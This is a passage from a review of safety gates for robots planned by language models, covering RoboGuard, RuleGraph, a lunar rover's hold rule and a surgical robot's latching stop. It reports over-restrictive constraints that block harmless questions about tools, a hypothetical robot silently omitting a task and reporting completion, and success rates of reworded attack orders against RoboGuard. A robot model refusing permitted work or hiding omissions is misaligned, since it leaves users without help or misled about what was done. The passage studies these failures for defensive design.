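RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of the ordinary tasks, such as finding a lost computer or counting chairs. But the physical test used only ten of them, and with ten successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to 31%. The tasks were also easy for RoboGuard, because none of the harmless orders in the main tests concerned a tool or a person. In one published example, the protected model's constraints forbid the robot to inspect a knife, a hammer or a drill because they could be used as weapons. Under those constraints, an owner who asked whether they had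 left the drill in the hall would get no answer.

The check uses one call to a language model and about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text). The researchers consider this little enough to run while the robot is working, but they do not report the delay in seconds.

The planner refused almost all the plainly worded harmful orders, whereas the newer models in the experiment by Sun and colleagues complied with most of theirs. Differences between the orders probably explain much of this gap. Most of RoboGuard's test orders state a harmful purpose, but the order about the can on the burner does not. RoboGuard's results therefore don't show that it would recognise a hazard that depends on an object's contents. A map that lists the can only as a can gives the protected model no basis for forbidding anything.

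The planner and the protected model in these tests were also both GPT-4o. Withholding the order from the protected model prevents an attacker from misleading both with the same words, but it doesn't help if neither recognises a hazard. Kim and colleagues warn about this risk in their proposal for two gates. Even models from different companies may share training data and make the same mistakes, so a language model is a weaker check on another language model than it appears.

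### Judging the plan and adjusting the motion

RoboGuard checks a plan but not the movements that carry it out. Kim and colleagues propose adding a gate for the motion. The plan gate would reject a plan only when necessary, and the motion gate would handle everything else with the smallest change that keeps the robot safe.

One reason is that rejecting a plan stops the whole task, while correcting a motion may change the robot's path by only a few centimetres or delay it by a few seconds. The motion gate can also use the robot's actual position instead of a forecast.

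A narrow corridor shows how the caution of the two gates can accumulate. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass a person in a corridor, and can leave at most 1.3 metres between them. It needs 0.5 metres to avoid a collision and another 0.5 metres because the person may move. A clearance of 1 metre is therefore enough. But if each gate adds its own 0.5 metres for the person's movement, the required clearance becomes 1.5 metres and the plan gate rejects the plan. (The figures are illustrative.)

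Kim and colleagues propose that the gates share this allowance. The plan gate approves the plan on condition that the motion gate can maintain the necessary distance, and rejects it or asks the user only if the motion gate reports that it can't. For this to work, the risk assessor has to pass on the location of the danger, because a single risk score for the whole scene would force the robot to be equally careful everywhere.

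Kim and colleagues do not test whether the two gates together complete more tasks than either alone. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) shows how to build part of their proposal. In its system, CORE, a model that interprets images infers which parts of the scene are unsafe in context. CORE marks these areas in the camera image, then uses a control barrier function like the patrol aircraft's to avoid them while changing the robot's motion as little as possible.

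Adjusting the motion works for hazards that depend on distance, speed or force. It would not help with the can of compressed air, because placing the can on a hot burner is unsafe however the robot does it. A plan gate that rarely refuses must still detect such cases, which language models controlling a robot missed most often.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that two checks are too few, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot looks around, a program can check whether the plan matches the order and respects the rest periods. The robot can learn that one room is closed for a medical procedure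 only from current sensor data. It can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while it is moving.

The argument shows that the checks must happen at different times, but they may not need three separate components. RoboGuard already updates its constraints from the current map before it approves a plan. Bensalem and colleagues want separate layers partly so that engineers can measure how reliable each one is. If each layer works in 99% of cases, all three work in at least 97%, even if their failures are related. But nobody yet has a good way to estimate those percentages for a language model, because its plans vary and each step depends on the previous ones. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything.

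*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models moved from choosing among a robot's existing skills to writing programs for it, and in 2026 to issuing low-level commands directly. This shift may soon leave a plan gate with less to check. RoboGuard can forbid going to the corridor because the plan names that action. If the model outputs only joint angles, another program must first work out what the movement will accomplish.

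### Repairing the order

A robot can leave out the unsafe part of an order and do the rest. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a system built to do this. In one example, a user wants an oven left on with its door open and an oven mitt put on the counter. RoboGuard accepted the dangerous part, and another system, SafePlan, refused the whole order. RuleGraph put the mitt on the counter and left out the rest.

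RuleGraph splits the order into subtasks and judges each one in the context of the whole order, since two harmless subtasks can be dangerous together. If they are, it removes as few subtasks as possible to break the combination. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans in stages, checking the result after each one. The program that judges a plan never receives the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't get a bad plan approved.

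RuleGraph carried out no harmful behaviour on RoboGuard's benchmark or on 97 longer orders that Taheri and colleagues wrote. Its task success rate was 98.6% on the benchmark and 83.5% on the longer orders. This is better on mixed orders than refusing everything, but language models make most of the judgements, so RuleGraph has no proof like the one for RoboGuard's second stage. It also drops any safety rule that would make an apparently legitimate subtask impossible, so if it wrongly accepts a dangerous subtask, it may drop the rule that would have caught the mistake.

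A repair can cause harm if the robot makes it silently. Suppose the caregiver's robot skips the closed room and reports that it has finished its round. The caregiver may assume that the resident in that room has had water. The robot should report any omission to someone who can still correct it.

### Refusing openly

An open refusal avoids this misunderstanding because the person knows at once that the robot will not carry out the order. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which accepts, rejects or defers each order before the planner writes anything. For accepted orders, SafeGate also checks the plan against formal safety conditions during execution. Its designers compared it with earlier systems on 230 tasks selected by experts.

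A refusal is more useful if it names the missing information. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the joints in the robot-arm experiment, it refused an order to put a screwdriver into a toaster in half of the physical trials. The stated reason was that it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool", which someone in the room could check in a few seconds. But that person also needs to know whether the missing fact was the only problem. Otherwise, the robot may carry out an order that is still dangerous.

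When a robot refuses an order that is only partly unsafe, it also discards the useful part. The user can give that part again as a separate order, which is easy if it involves only an oven mitt but much harder if it is a long list of tasks.

### Holding until the facts are known

A robot on the Moon may not be able to consult a person before it has to act. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a safety layer for a lunar maintenance rover that uses a language model to plan its work. The layer allows an action the rover can undo unless a precondition is known to be false, but it allows an irreversible action only when every precondition is known to be true.

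In the main example, a power unit has failed and the only spare module is faulty. Good modules are available in other units, but removing one from a live unit permanently damages its connector and requires approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon. While waiting, the rover can take the failed module out of the broken unit, because it can reverse that step. It removes the good module only after approval arrives.

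If a fact is missing, the safety layer finds the quickest set of measurements that would establish it before any deadline. If no such set exists, or operators on Earth refuse it, the rover enters a "certified hold". The rover names the blocked action and can prove that there is no safe way left to carry it out during that mission, whereas an ordinary safety stop shows only that the robot has run out of instructions.

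Huang and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler rules. They measured the share of trials with a dangerous action in simplified simulations with accurate sensors, and got the other results from a detailed simulation of the rover.

| When the rover may act | Trials with a dangerous irreversible action | Missions completed | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when every precondition is known to be true | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1,098 seconds |
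| Known to be true for irreversible actions, not known to be false for others | 0% | 25 of 27 | 991 seconds |
| Whenever no precondition is known to be false | 7% | 24 of 27 | 801 seconds |

The middle rule was as safe as checking everything and took about 10% less time. In 58 detailed runs under this rule, the planner proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The safety layer held back all 23. For a delivery, the check usually meant reading one label, which took 5.7 seconds.

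The mission times exclude the language model's response time, a median of 744 seconds per run, because the researchers stopped the clock during its calls. A rover with similar computers would therefore need far longer. The guarantee also requires accurate sensors. In the simplified simulations, no dangerous action occurred when up to 2% of sensor readings were wrong, but when 5% were wrong, 2 of 1,000 trials included a dangerous action. The simulated rover's measured error rate was 0.7%.

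An action classified as reversible may be impossible to undo if it fails. The designers classified picking up and putting down objects at ordinary supports as reversible, but in five runs an item came to rest off its supports and the rover could not pick it up again. On the Moon, this ended the delivery. Near people, dropping a knife or a pan of hot oil could injure someone, so a household robot's designers would have to consider what happens when an action fails, as well as whether the robot can undo it when it succeeds.

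### Stopping until a person restarts the robot

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot of the same name that hands instruments to a surgeon and has several safety responses of increasing strength. The robot slows down as it approaches the area around the surgeon and stops at the edge. During a handover, a model monitors the camera images and makes the robot move away if the surgeon comes unexpectedly close. The handover can continue once it is safe again.

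A third component monitors the forces on the robot and the movement of its joints. If it detects an abnormal force, excessive speed or persistent shaking, it stops the robot and keeps it stopped until someone restarts it. At each moment t, the rule is

stopped(t) = fault(t) or (stopped(t − 1) and no restart signal).

The robot restarts only if it receives the restart signal after the fault has cleared. Waiting for the signal makes sense after an unusual force reading, because the robot may have hit someone or damaged a joint, and the reading can return to normal while the person is still hurt.

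The researchers tested the robot in a mock operating room. When the danger was outside the cameras' view, the robot responded in two of five trials without the force sensors and in all five with them. With so few trials, a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of 57%. The difference in speed is more informative. The force sensors triggered a response in 20 milliseconds on average, while the camera model took 4.8 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2.4 metres in that time, so the camera model is far too slow to prevent most collisions by itself. With all its safety components active, the robot delivered the right object in 14 of 15 single tasks and completed six of seven longer ones.

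A stop that only a person can end works best when someone is nearby and free to respond. A surgeon with both hands occupied may not be free, and a robot that stops while holding an instrument over the patient could get in the way. If the rover on the Moon stopped this way, it would have to wait for Earth to rise again, which takes 13 days in the simulated mission. The rover can continue with reversible work because its designers know which fact is missing, whereas an unexplained force could have almost any cause.

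### Errors in translating the rules

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage enforces the constraints whatever plan it receives. When the robot still did something harmful in their tests, the protected model had failed to write an appropriate constraint. It had trouble with rules about timing and with objects such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on how the protected model is configured. In tests with automatically reworded orders in a simulated office building, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned step by step before writing constraints. The rate was 12.8% without this reasoning, and 25.7% when the model's output was also more random. The proof was equally valid for all three versions.

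The doorway constraint has a less obvious problem. According to the protected model's explanation in the published example, the robot must leave the doorway "immediately", but the formula only requires it to leave eventually. Read literally, the formula may not require even that, because it refers to the command to go to the doorway, not to the robot's position. Carrying out a different command, such as inspecting the door, counts as leaving. A plan to go to the doorway, inspect the door and answer from there would satisfy the constraint while the robot blocked the exit.

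The same example forbids the robot from entering a place called construction_1 because it is hazardous, while the other constraints use the name construction_area_1. If these are the same place, the hazard constraint has no effect. The robot still stays out, but only because a different constraint protects a person who is there. If the person left, neither constraint would keep the robot out.

Language models translate most simple rules correctly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they got perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of a set of written requirements. But for one requirement, several models often wrote the "if … then" in the wrong direction. Reversing "if the robot is holding a knife, it does not touch anyone" gives "if the robot is not touching anyone, it is holding a knife". The reversed rule would allow the robot to touch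 someone while holding a knife, which the original rule forbids.

Some systems have a model translate an order several times and keep the most common result. This removes random mistakes but would keep any mistake the model makes most of the time. Longer rules are also harder to translate. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the formulas became more complex and the text longer. Taheri and colleagues found that constraints for long, mixed orders could be incomplete or wrong.

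Designers could test each constraint before using it by running it on a few short plans that a person has already marked safe or unsafe. A plan that ends with the robot standing in the doorway would expose the problem with the doorway constraint. A person can't check every constraint if the robot writes new ones whenever its map changes, but an engineer could write and test general patterns in advance and let the model fill in only the names of places and objects.

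Testing the translation doesn't help when a rule is missing. RoboGuard's three rules protect people and their privacy and keep the robot out of hazardous areas, but unlike RuleGraph's rules, they don't mention damage to property. A robot could drive through wet paint on its way to check the door, then back across the carpet, and still satisfy every RoboGuard constraint.
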